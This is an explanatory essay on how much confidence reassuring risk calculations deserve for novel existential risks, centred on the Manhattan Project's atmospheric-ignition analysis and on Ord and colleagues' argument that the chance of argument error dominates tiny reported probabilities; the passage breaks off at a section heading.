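# Do calculations that a catastrophe is implausible justify confidence about new existential risks?

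## What does a reassuring risk analysis claim?

A risk analysis is a reasoned argument, often with calculations, about whether a harm will occur and how likely it is. Most risk analyses deal with things like bridges, drugs and power stations, but a few deal with the survival of everyone. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists worked out whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight. Decades later, other physicists examined whether new particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Both groups concluded that the disaster would almost certainly not happen. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now publish assessments of whether their systems could cause a catastrophe. Physicists and philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about how much confidence a reassuring conclusion deserves when nobody has ever tried the thing in question and a mistake would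 be final.

A minister might have to approve or refuse an experiment of this sort after competent scientists report that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world. What probability should she herself give to that outcome? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask almost exactly this question in *Probing the Improbable*, and they call the obvious answer, one in a billion, naive. To see why, the minister has to know what is at stake and what sort of claim the scientists have made.

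### The stakes

The usual and more precise term for "ending the world" is existential catastrophe, an event that kills all of humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they harm each one, and reserved "existential" for those that affect everyone and allow no recovery. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a worldwide tyranny that lasted ten years would be horrible, but neither would count, because humanity could eventually recover.

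Why would a busy minister spend an afternoon on a chance of one in a billion? Because of what it multiplies. Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe times the number of people it would kill. With about eight billion people alive, the report implies

1/1,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 expected deaths.

The word "expected" misleads people here, because the eight deaths are an average over everything that might happen. The most likely result of the experiment is that no one dies, as the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), which works through the same kind of calculation. The average lets the minister compare a tiny chance of an enormous loss with losses of a more familiar size. Eight is also a minimum, since it leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

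Many specialists use "risk" to mean this product rather than the probability alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, and some analysts now accept no other. Two people can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether "the risk" is small. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) gives a rule of thumb that works with both usages: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

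### Four kinds of reassurance

Scientists who want to tell the public that a catastrophe will not happen can claim that it is impossible, estimate its probability, put an upper bound on its probability, or give a verdict in words. These claims differ a good deal, but newspapers tend to report all four as "scientists say it's safe".

A claim of impossibility puts the probability at zero. Bostrom makes one in passing when he writes that nuclear reactors have no chance of destroying the whole planet. Such a claim usually rests on there being no mechanism by which the cause could produce the harm. Its great appeal is that it doesn't depend on accident statistics, but it does depend on the theory behind it being right.

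A probability estimate is the analysts' best single figure, and the true value may be higher or lower. Two estimates can be stated in the same form but differ greatly in how well they are supported. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth in the coming century as about 1 in 120,000. That figure is well supported, because astronomers have identified the paths of 95% of the asteroids of that size. There is far less support for the estimate by Toby Ord, first author of *Probing the Improbable*, that the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century is about one in six. Ord offers it only as the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to treat it as containing some guesswork.

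An upper bound is a value that analysts claim the risk does not exceed. For example, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, conclude that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They infer this from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If a species faces a constant yearly extinction risk μ, its chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). When μ is 1 in 14,000 and t is 200,000, that chance is below one in a million, so anyone who believes the yearly risk is that high must also believe that humanity has been extremely lucky to survive.

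That doesn't rule out any lower value. The true figure could be one in a million a year, or one in a hundred million, and either would fit the fossil evidence of how long humans have survived. So the result doesn't mean that the risk is 1 in 14,000.

The bound is as high as it is partly because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose conservative assumptions, meaning ones that overstate the danger where knowledge is lacking. They based their firmest claim on the shortest record. Starting the record with a Moroccan fossil about 315,000 years old would have lowered the bound to 1 in 22,800, and starting it with the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago would have lowered it below 1 in 140,000. They also did not account for modern technology making some natural dangers easier to survive. These choices make the bound weaker but harder to overturn. A high upper bound may therefore reflect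 great ignorance even when there is no danger.

Kent recommends that a minister who is given an upper bound on a risk assume the risk is that high. If scientists assure her that the risk is at most one in a billion, she should ask whether she would go ahead if she knew it was exactly one in a billion. If she would not, the bound is not enough by itself to justify going ahead, though it may still help as part of a larger case.

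Some experts describe a risk only in words, which makes their estimates hard to compare with others. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite two researchers who consider the probability that an engineered pathogen would, more or less on its own, cause human extinction "extremely low", though they don't rule it out. They also cite Ord, who puts the same risk as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Because "extremely low" doesn't correspond to a specific number, we can't tell whether these estimates differ by a factor of ten or a factor of a million.

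Some institutions define words like "unlikely" numerically. On the scale in *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, "unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means anything under 1%. (Later IPCC reports widened "unlikely" to 0 to 33%.) A scale like this works well for sea levels and harvests, but it is too coarse for existential risks because it doesn't distinguish between probabilities below 1%. Risks of 1 in 200 and one in a billion are both "exceptionally unlikely", but for a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, the expected deaths are forty million in the first case and eight in the second. Kent quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who wrote in a discussion of a collider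 that the word "unlikely", "however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough".

### Why nobody can look up the answer

For most dangers, we can check experts' risk estimates without following their reasoning, by counting how often the harm occurs. IATA (2026), the trade association of the world's airlines, recorded 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, among 38.7 million flights in 2025. If an engineer had claimed beforehand that the chance of a fatal accident was one in a billion per flight, her estimate would have implied about 0.04 fatal accidents that year, not eight. Her critics could tell that her calculation was wrong without finding the error.

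Counting accidents also shows whether flying is getting safer. IATA puts the rate at one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, and its director general credits the improvement to common standards and the use of safety data. IATA therefore criticizes governments that fail to investigate accidents properly. It found that only 63% of the investigations states should have carried out for accidents between 2019 and 2023 had ended in a report that met their treaty obligations.

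A novel risk is a danger from something never done before, so there is no frequency of past accidents to go by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with machine parts. Engineers can infer how often a familiar component fails from long, well-documented use, and for practical purposes they can treat that frequency as known. For a new type of component, they have only what experts expect. Those expectations may be excellent, but they can't be checked against anything outside the experts' reasoning until the component is used.

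Small asteroids hit the Earth more often than large ones, and Bostrom notes that experience of the small ones helps us estimate the risk from large ones. But he adds that most serious existential risks have no such precedent. Humanity's long survival lets us put an upper limit only on the risk from dangers that earlier humans also faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can give no similar guarantee for new dangers.

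"One in a billion" has to express a degree of belief, the confidence that the available evidence supports, because there is no frequency for it to refer to. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of someone who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. It is not, so in one sense she is in no danger, but she still has to decide whether to pick it up based only on what she knows. Bostrom similarly counts the first atomic bomb test as a real existential risk for the people who faced the decision, even though later knowledge showed that the feared outcome was physically impossible.

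New technologies start without a safety record, and most acquire one by going wrong. Before car makers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design accordingly. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, though mostly slightly. Engineers then studied the real accidents and made such injuries much rarer and milder. Since people can learn from some novel risks in this way, Price slightly overstates the case in writing that novel risks do not allow the luxury of learning by trial and error. The claim is fully true of existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to learn from the first failure.

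Past successes are some evidence that a technology is safe, but limited evidence. A technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe at each use would still get through its first hundred uses unharmed about nine times out of ten, and its operators would by then feel very safe. Testing an estimate of one in a billion by experience alone would take roughly a billion trials. When the minister decides, she has the scientists' argument but no independent record to check it against.

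### The condition attached to the figure

Suppose a commuter's bus is late on half of all icy mornings and on one in ten of the others. The probability that it is late is then 50% given ice and 10% given no ice. These are conditional probabilities, because each is the probability of one thing if another is true. If the bus company printed "one in ten" in its leaflet, the figure would be correct for mornings without ice. A passenger who repeated it in January without checking for ice would be ignoring that condition.

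Ord and colleagues argue that readers of risk reports do this all the time. The scientists who wrote the minister's report reasoned from theories, measurements and calculations to the figure of one in a billion. If there is a serious mistake anywhere in that argument, the figure loses its support. So they have given her the probability of catastrophe given that their argument is sound. In symbols this is P(X|A), "the probability of X given A", where X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. The minister wants P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

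The condition applies to all four kinds of reassurance. A proof of impossibility makes P(X|A) zero, but P(X) can still be above zero because the proof may contain an error. The upper bound on natural extinction assumes that people today face natural dangers no greater than their ancestors did. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report an objection from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation has fragile systems that early humans did not depend on. If he is right, the bound could fail for people now alive even if the arithmetic is correct. A description of the risk as "extremely low" also depends on the analysis being right, just as a numerical estimate does.

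A risk analysis that uses conservative assumptions still depends on its model being correct, although such assumptions are often presented as if they removed that dependence. An analyst who is unsure of a quantity and enters the worst value the data allow protects the result against an uncertainty she knows about, but not against a process she left out of her equations because she had never heard of it.

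The particle physicist Lisa Randall has gone further. In a remark that appears in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), she called a prediction of low risk meaningless if its underlying assumptions are much more uncertain than the prediction allows. "Meaningless" seems too harsh, because it is useful for the minister to know that she has almost nothing to fear if the scientists are right. She will then want to know how likely they are to be right, and they can partly answer that in their report. They can give two separate arguments for the same conclusion, so that the second still stands if the first fails, a practice Ord and colleagues encourage. But no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken, so assessing that possibility takes a further argument about the first one.

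## Could the first atomic bombs have ignited the atmosphere?

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, faced a decision much like the minister's. Some of them wondered whether the heat of the explosion could start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere. To Kent, this seems to be the first time anyone seriously considered how an experiment might end the world. Writers have often retold the story, introducing wrong dates and numbers.

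### Teller's question

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium and plutonium. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing into heavier ones, as they do in the Sun. But all nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide very fast, which in practice requires the material to be extremely hot.

In July 1942 a small group of theorists met in Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller was interested in a second kind of bomb, in which a fission explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He asked whether a bomb that could ignite deuterium might also ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy.

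Bethe described what happened next in a 1991 interview, and the journalist John Horgan later published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their mutual repulsion, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller quickly accepted this, as did Oppenheimer when he returned.

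Compton seems to have been less reassured. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he recalled that he and Oppenheimer thought further experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite (cited in Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). According to Bethe, Compton kept worrying because he never saw Bethe's calculations or the better ones that Konopinski made later.

Even the date of Oppenheimer's trip is uncertain. Wiescher and Langanke put it in the summer of 1942, and Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, puts it in July 1943. The earlier date is more likely, because Bethe remembered Oppenheimer leaving while the Berkeley group was still discussing the problem. (Bethe was speaking nearly fifty years later about an argument he had won, so his memory of how fast everyone agreed with him deserves some caution.)

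### What the project had on paper

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, who Bethe says wrote "one or two very good papers on it". One of these may be a report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote in 1943. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, says on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that he has found a reference to this report, numbered LA-001, but has never seen it. So there is little evidence of exactly what argument the project relied on when it exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test of 16 July 1945.

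The document usually cited is a different one, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Many accounts place it before the test or let readers assume it came first. Ball's article, for instance, goes straight from the wartime scare to LA-602 without dating the report. Such accounts make it look as though the project had a full written argument, with a calculated margin of safety, before it took the risk. Wellerstein thinks the wartime reasoning was probably similar, but says he doesn't know.

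The same caution applies to a much-quoted line in the official history of Los Alamos, that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. That judgment was written after the war, in 1946 or 1947 according to the title page of *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961).

The closest we have to a statement from the time of the test is a letter Teller sent to the physicist Enrico Fermi on 31 October 1945. Teller was answering questions about the "Super", his proposed hydrogen bomb, and wrote that there was not the remotest possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere. He added that in his opinion the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein, who quotes the letter on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, points out that Teller had a reason to exaggerate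 the earlier uncertainty, since it made his present certainty look better. That seems right, but it is still striking that someone who had done the work described it this way three months after the test.

The following spring, the American navy and army were preparing Operation Crossroads, a series of tests that would include an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to Bethe about the danger of starting fusion in the water. Bridgman worked on high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the form of the argument. He wrote that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen far into new territory, and he found the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe very weak.

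According to Wellerstein, Bridgman didn't really expect the world to end. He was more afraid that the public would one day learn that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence and turn against science as a whole. Bridgman's letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, in March 1946. Wellerstein wonders whether it prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write LA-602 five months later. The timing fits, but he has no evidence that it did.

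### How the calculation works

A fire spreads through a pile of logs only if each burning log heats its neighbours faster than they cool. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same test to nuclear burning in air, which can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. They knew several of the quantities poorly, so their explicit policy was to make conservative assumptions at every doubtful point.

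The three physicists first considered which reaction could supply the energy. Oxygen, carbon and the rare gases are much more stable than nitrogen and would release comparatively little, so the main concern was the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei. The most dangerous version of this reaction produces a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus (an "alpha particle") and releases 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to single nuclei). Some nitrogen collisions would release less, but they assumed 17.7 MeV every time.

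Next they needed to know how often nitrogen nuclei would fuse, and nobody had measured this. Physicists express such a rate as a "cross section", the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The unit is the barn, which is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used the geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, which amounts to assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse. The energy gained each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is then

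gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV.

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds that nuclei have at a given temperature, and the factor of a half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. The paper's first calculation fixes σ at 2 barns for all speeds, which is the more alarming assumption. Its second calculation is more realistic, with σ falling steeply at low speeds, where electrical repulsion keeps most nuclei apart.

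They also checked whether other reactions could add much. Particles from one fusion might strike fresh nitrogen and cause more reactions, but measurements with neutrons had found cross sections of at most about an eighth of a barn. Air normally contains little hydrogen, but an explosion over the sea could add more by throwing up clouds of steam. They found hydrogen reacting with nitrogen less dangerous than nitrogen reacting with itself.

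They then considered how the hot region would lose energy. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays called *bremsstrahlung* (German for "braking radiation") when they swerve near a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region and no longer helps sustain the reaction. A large enough region would trap the radiation, but filling that much space with radiation at the required temperature would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the reactions could supply.

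LA-602 calls the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". Burning could sustain itself only if this factor fell below 1, and in the report's calculations it never did, at any temperature. However, the factor shrinks quickly as the air gets hotter, because faster nuclei overcome their repulsion more often. At a temperature just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), it is about 1.6. The summary of LA-602, reprinted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, calls this "the only disquieting feature".

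A margin of 1.6 sounds thin for the survival of life on Earth. If nitrogen had fused twice as readily as they assumed, it would have vanished. But the air has to reach 10 MeV first, and it isn't enough to heat a small pocket of it, because the alpha particles would fly out of the pocket and deposit their energy in the cold air outside. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres in air, so the authors considered a sphere of that radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take about 7.5 × 10³² MeV. Complete fission of one kilogram of bomb material yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would have to burn

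(7.5 × 10³²) / (5 × 10²⁶) = 1.5 million kilograms.

The Trinity explosion released energy equal to about 20 kilotons of TNT, which corresponds to the fission of roughly one kilogram of material. Most of a fission bomb's energy goes into radiation, so an estimated 1% at most would be available to heat the air to such temperatures. On these figures, Trinity fell short by a factor of about 150 million. Wiescher and Langanke say that nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

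A hydrogen bomb might waste less of its energy as radiation, because deuterium nuclei have a smaller charge and make electrons radiate less. The paper therefore also considered bombs far larger than any then planned, which would themselves occupy more than 1,000 cubic metres, about the volume of a cube ten metres on each side. For these it included a further energy loss, named after the same Arthur Compton. X-rays escape from a small hot region, but in a large one they are likely to hit electrons on the way out. Because the electrons are so hot, the X-rays usually gain energy from these collisions and carry it off. The wider the burning spreads, the more energy it loses in this way. According to the paper's calculations, this loss would quench the reaction after a distance that was small compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

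So the safety of Trinity depended on more than the margin of 1.6. A factor-of-two error in the fusion rate could have eliminated that margin, but it would not have given the bomb more energy to heat the air.

### The caveats at the end

The last page of LA-602 contains surprising reservations. The argument about quenching assumes that the reaction advances as a simple flat front. LA-602 concedes a "distant probability", as quoted by Kent, that the air might burn in some more complicated way, to which its analysis would not apply. It also notes that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still be catastrophic for the whole world, because of ground shock and radioactive contamination. LA-602 concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread is even less likely. But it calls further work highly desirable, since the argument is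 complex and lacks "satisfactory experimental foundations".

Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) gives the report's conclusion as "no risk of a chain reaction", but the report's own wording varies. Its summary states that no chain reaction is "likely" to start at any temperature and, a few lines later, that one is "impossible" even with enormous bombs. The last page states that it is unreasonable to expect one. The report gives no probability.

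### Three in a million

One number did become attached to the story, through a Sunday newspaper supplement. On 8 March 1959 *The American Weekly* published an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton about the wartime scare. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above "approximately three in one million". In her account, the calculated figure was slightly lower and the project went on. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

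In Buck's version, three in a million was the highest risk that Compton would accept, and the estimate happened to fall just below it. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such an estimate. LA-602 gives no probability, nor any results from which a reader could work one out. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in April 2000, Bethe replied through another physicist, Kurt Gottfried, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In 1976 Bethe had instead blamed Buck, writing that she "completely misunderstood" Compton.

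Kent thinks Compton probably did say it. Compton had been accused in print of gambling with the future of humanity, which gave him good reason to correct the record, and as far as Kent knows he never tried. Ball is more suspicious of Buck. He notes in Nautilus that many of the quotations in her article match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. In either case, nobody has produced the calculation.

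The number changed further as people repeated it. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley gave "slightly less than three parts in a million" as the probability that the project had found. Horgan, in a note to his interview with Bethe, gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million. Three in a million is about one in 333,000, so this slip makes the probability nine times smaller. The figure also inspired a term in the debate about AI, where some researchers call the estimated probability of losing control of a very advanced system the "Compton constant".

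### Was the conclusion true?

Everything scientists have learned since indicates that it was. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists there, later recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were needed. The experimenters found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. The assumption really was conservative, though nobody could have confirmed this by experiment in 1945.

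The weapons designers had expected an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium easily, but they found it very difficult. Wellerstein thinks this difficulty by itself answers the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. If starting a large fusion reaction on purpose requires the best available fuel and a very particular arrangement, an accidental one in open air is hardly plausible.

Wiescher and Langanke say the fear nevertheless persisted throughout the test programme, as explosions became up to a thousand times more powerful and some took place underwater, where the material is denser and contains more hydrogen. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever, the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, without igniting the atmosphere. According to Today I Found Out, there have been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since Trinity.

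Dudley remained unconvinced, and his article "The Ultimate Catastrophe", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975, warned that a bomb might still ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the sea. Bethe wrote a scornful reply, which Inside Science quotes: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, sent the government a classified letter that called a fusion reaction in the atmosphere or the sea "completely impossible". Ordinary readers may have had no way to check who was right. Ball says that the government declassified LA-602 in 1973, but Wiescher and Langanke give 1979, which would mean the report was still secret during the dispute.

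Still, Dudley's main request, that somebody redo the calculations on a modern computer, was reasonable. Wellerstein thinks it led to the most thorough treatment of the question, which Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore published in *Physical Review A* in 1979. Weaver and Wood asked what conditions any nuclear burning would have to meet to travel an unlimited distance through an atmosphere or an ocean. They covered the case in which the hot gas is at about the same temperature as the radiation inside it, and the case in which the gas is much hotter. They concluded that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans can meet these conditions under any circumstances.

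This is a better kind of argument than the one in LA-602. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had shown that the most dangerous process they could think of would die out, but that didn't rule out one they hadn't thought of. Weaver and Wood were much less likely to miss a dangerous process because they used a condition that every such process must satisfy, although they still had to assume that the atmosphere is a flat, layered sheet.

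They also calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. As Wellerstein reports on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium as they contain, one part in 300 instead of one in 6,000. Even then, igniting them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb, with 400,000 times the energy of the Tsar Bomba.

### Was the confidence justified in July 1945?

The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, and could not have, but that doesn't show how sure the physicists were entitled to be beforehand, just as winning a bet on a horse doesn't show that it was sensible to stake your house on it.

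Bethe was completely sure that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He told Horgan that the possibility never crossed his mind at the test, and that he was worrying about whether the initiator, which he had helped design, would work. He had good reason to be sure, because he was an authority on fusion and electrical repulsion between nuclei was among the best understood things in physics. The shortfall in energy was also enormous, and anyone who knew the size of the explosion and the range of an alpha particle in air could have roughly estimated it. For Trinity to ignite the air, physicists would have had to be wrong about something much more basic than the fusion rate of nitrogen.

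Others near the top of the project were less certain. James Conant, one of its senior administrators, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he instantly thought the atmosphere really had caught fire. He recalled that people had joked about it a few minutes earlier. Bethe said that Fermi didn't believe in the danger and offered to take bets on the end of the world only to relieve the tension, though writers often cite the offer as a sign of real doubt.

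Wiescher and Langanke think "impossible" would not have been a fair word to use in 1945, because nobody had measured the relevant fusion rates. LA-602 drew on at least as much knowledge in August 1946 as had been available at the test, and it still allowed for a form of burning that it had not analysed. That was sensible. In 1954 the designers of another American bomb, Castle Bravo, badly underestimated its power because they had neglected an important reaction. When Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition was simply impossible, he was right about the physics, but he had thirty years of measurements and tests that nobody had in 1945.

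A physicist who had worked through the problem therefore seems to have been justified in being very confident, though not certain. It is harder to say this of the project as a whole, because the 1943 report is missing and we can't tell how much of the later argument anyone had written down by July 1945. The work was also secret, so the people who checked the calculation were colleagues of those who made it, and a critic like Bridgman could only complain afterwards. According to Buck, the decision to continue was Compton's, but he was in the weakest position to judge the risk. By Bethe's account, he had seen neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's, so he had to take his colleagues' word.

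## How does a possible error change the estimate?

A minister who reads a report on a dangerous experiment is in much the same position as Compton. She knows what the scientists concluded and that scientists make mistakes. In 2008, Toby Ord wrote about this problem in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a short post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics. In 2010, Ord and colleagues published a fuller argument in the *Journal of Risk Research*, with a formula that combines the chance of a mistake with the figure in the report.

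### The argument and its formula

Ord and colleagues point out that a report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound, and that its authors are fallible. Anyone who checked a billion arguments that all looked watertight would probably find many with hidden flaws, so the probability of argument error, P(not A), is likely to be far higher than one in a billion. A flaw would remove the reason for thinking the catastrophe so improbable, but the catastrophe might still happen. The minister would then need another figure for the danger, which is the residual probability, P(X|not A).

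The rest is ordinary probability theory. If the catastrophe happens, then either the argument was sound or it was flawed. It can't have been both, so the two chances add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. If one winter morning in five is icy, and the commuter's bus is late on half of the icy mornings, then one morning in ten is both icy and a late one. Rewriting both parts of the sum in this way gives

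P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

For the bus, which is late on one in ten mornings without ice, this comes to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18. A passenger who hasn't looked outside should therefore put the chance of a late bus at 18%, rather than the leaflet's 10%. The minister's estimate is likewise a weighted average of the scientists' figure and the figure she would use if she knew their argument had failed. The weights depend on how much she trusts the argument.

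Ord and colleagues suppose that the report gives one in a billion, and that its argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. They also suppose that the catastrophe is most unlikely even if there is a flaw, and give that one in a thousand as well. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and it raises the expected deaths from eight to about eight thousand. Nearly all of the new figure comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the world did end, the likely explanation would be that the scientists had got something wrong, and only about one time in a thousand that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

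The two values of one in a thousand are only illustrations. The table shows how P(X) changes when both vary and the reported probability stays at one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | P(X) if a flaw leaves a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe | P(X) if it leaves 1 in 1,000 | P(X) if it leaves 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
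| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9.9 million | 1 in 909 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 9.9 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 999 million |

The reported figure has almost no effect on the estimate once it is much smaller than the product of the two unknowns. In the top left corner of the table, P(X) is a million times higher than the report's figure, and it would be almost the same if the scientists had written "one in a trillion" or "impossible". In the bottom right corner, the minister can accept the report's figure, but only because she trusts the argument almost completely and also thinks a catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the argument were flawed.

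Suppose the scientists spend five more years refining their work and lower the reported probability from one in a billion to one in a trillion. If the new argument is as likely to be flawed as the old one, the minister's estimate falls only from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million. Having someone check the original argument would have helped her much more.

Adjusting an estimate for possible error isn't worthwhile for everyday risks. It matters only when the estimated probability is very low and the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues point out that the possibility of error might raise an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, a negligible change, whereas the same addition would double an estimate of 0.001%. Even then, an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire doesn't warrant a government minister's attention, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths does.

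### Theory, model and calculation

It is hard to say how likely a flaw is without saying what kind of flaw. Ord's blog post dealt only with mistaken theories. He wrote that physicists in the late nineteenth century would have said there was no chance of an experiment curving space and time, and would also have calculated that lasers were impossible. They had a great deal of evidence for Newton's physics, and their calculations could have been free of errors.

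In the later paper, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, such as Newton's. The theory alone doesn't say anything about this asteroid. She has to build a model from its measured position, speed and mass, and decide whether she can ignore the pull of the other planets. Then she has to do the calculations. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

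P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

"Adequate" is a deliberately modest word. Newton's theory is false, strictly speaking, but it predicts the paths of most asteroids accurately enough. The model's probability is conditional on the theory because a model built on a bad theory is less likely to be any good. The calculations get no such condition, since a sum is right or wrong whatever it describes. (That may be slightly too tidy. If a team has muddled its units, one might reasonably wonder about its modelling as well.)

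Suppose an analyst puts these three probabilities at 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%. Their product is about 98.4%, so the chance of a flaw is about 1.6%, and most of it comes from the model. Even if her colleagues checked the arithmetic and made the calculations certain, the chance of a flaw would still be about 1.1%.

Serious projects have made errors in both their calculations and their models. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. The designers of Castle Bravo understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that turned out to supply most of the bomb's energy. The yield was fifteen megatons, compared with the four to eight they had predicted.

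Risk analysts commonly distinguish between parameter uncertainty (doubt about the numbers that go into the equations) and model uncertainty (doubt about whether the equations are the right ones). Ord and colleagues call this distinction "unnecessarily crude" for their purpose. It omits unnoticed calculation errors, because an analyst comparing models assumes that she has calculated each one correctly. It also omits the failure of a background theory, which comparing models won't reveal if they all rest on that theory.

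The 1946 report on atmospheric ignition illustrates the difference between doubts about a parameter, the background theory and the model. The fusion rate was an unknown parameter, but the report allowed for that, and the background theory was secure. The model was the weak point because it assumed a simple flat front.

### Why caution about the inputs is not enough

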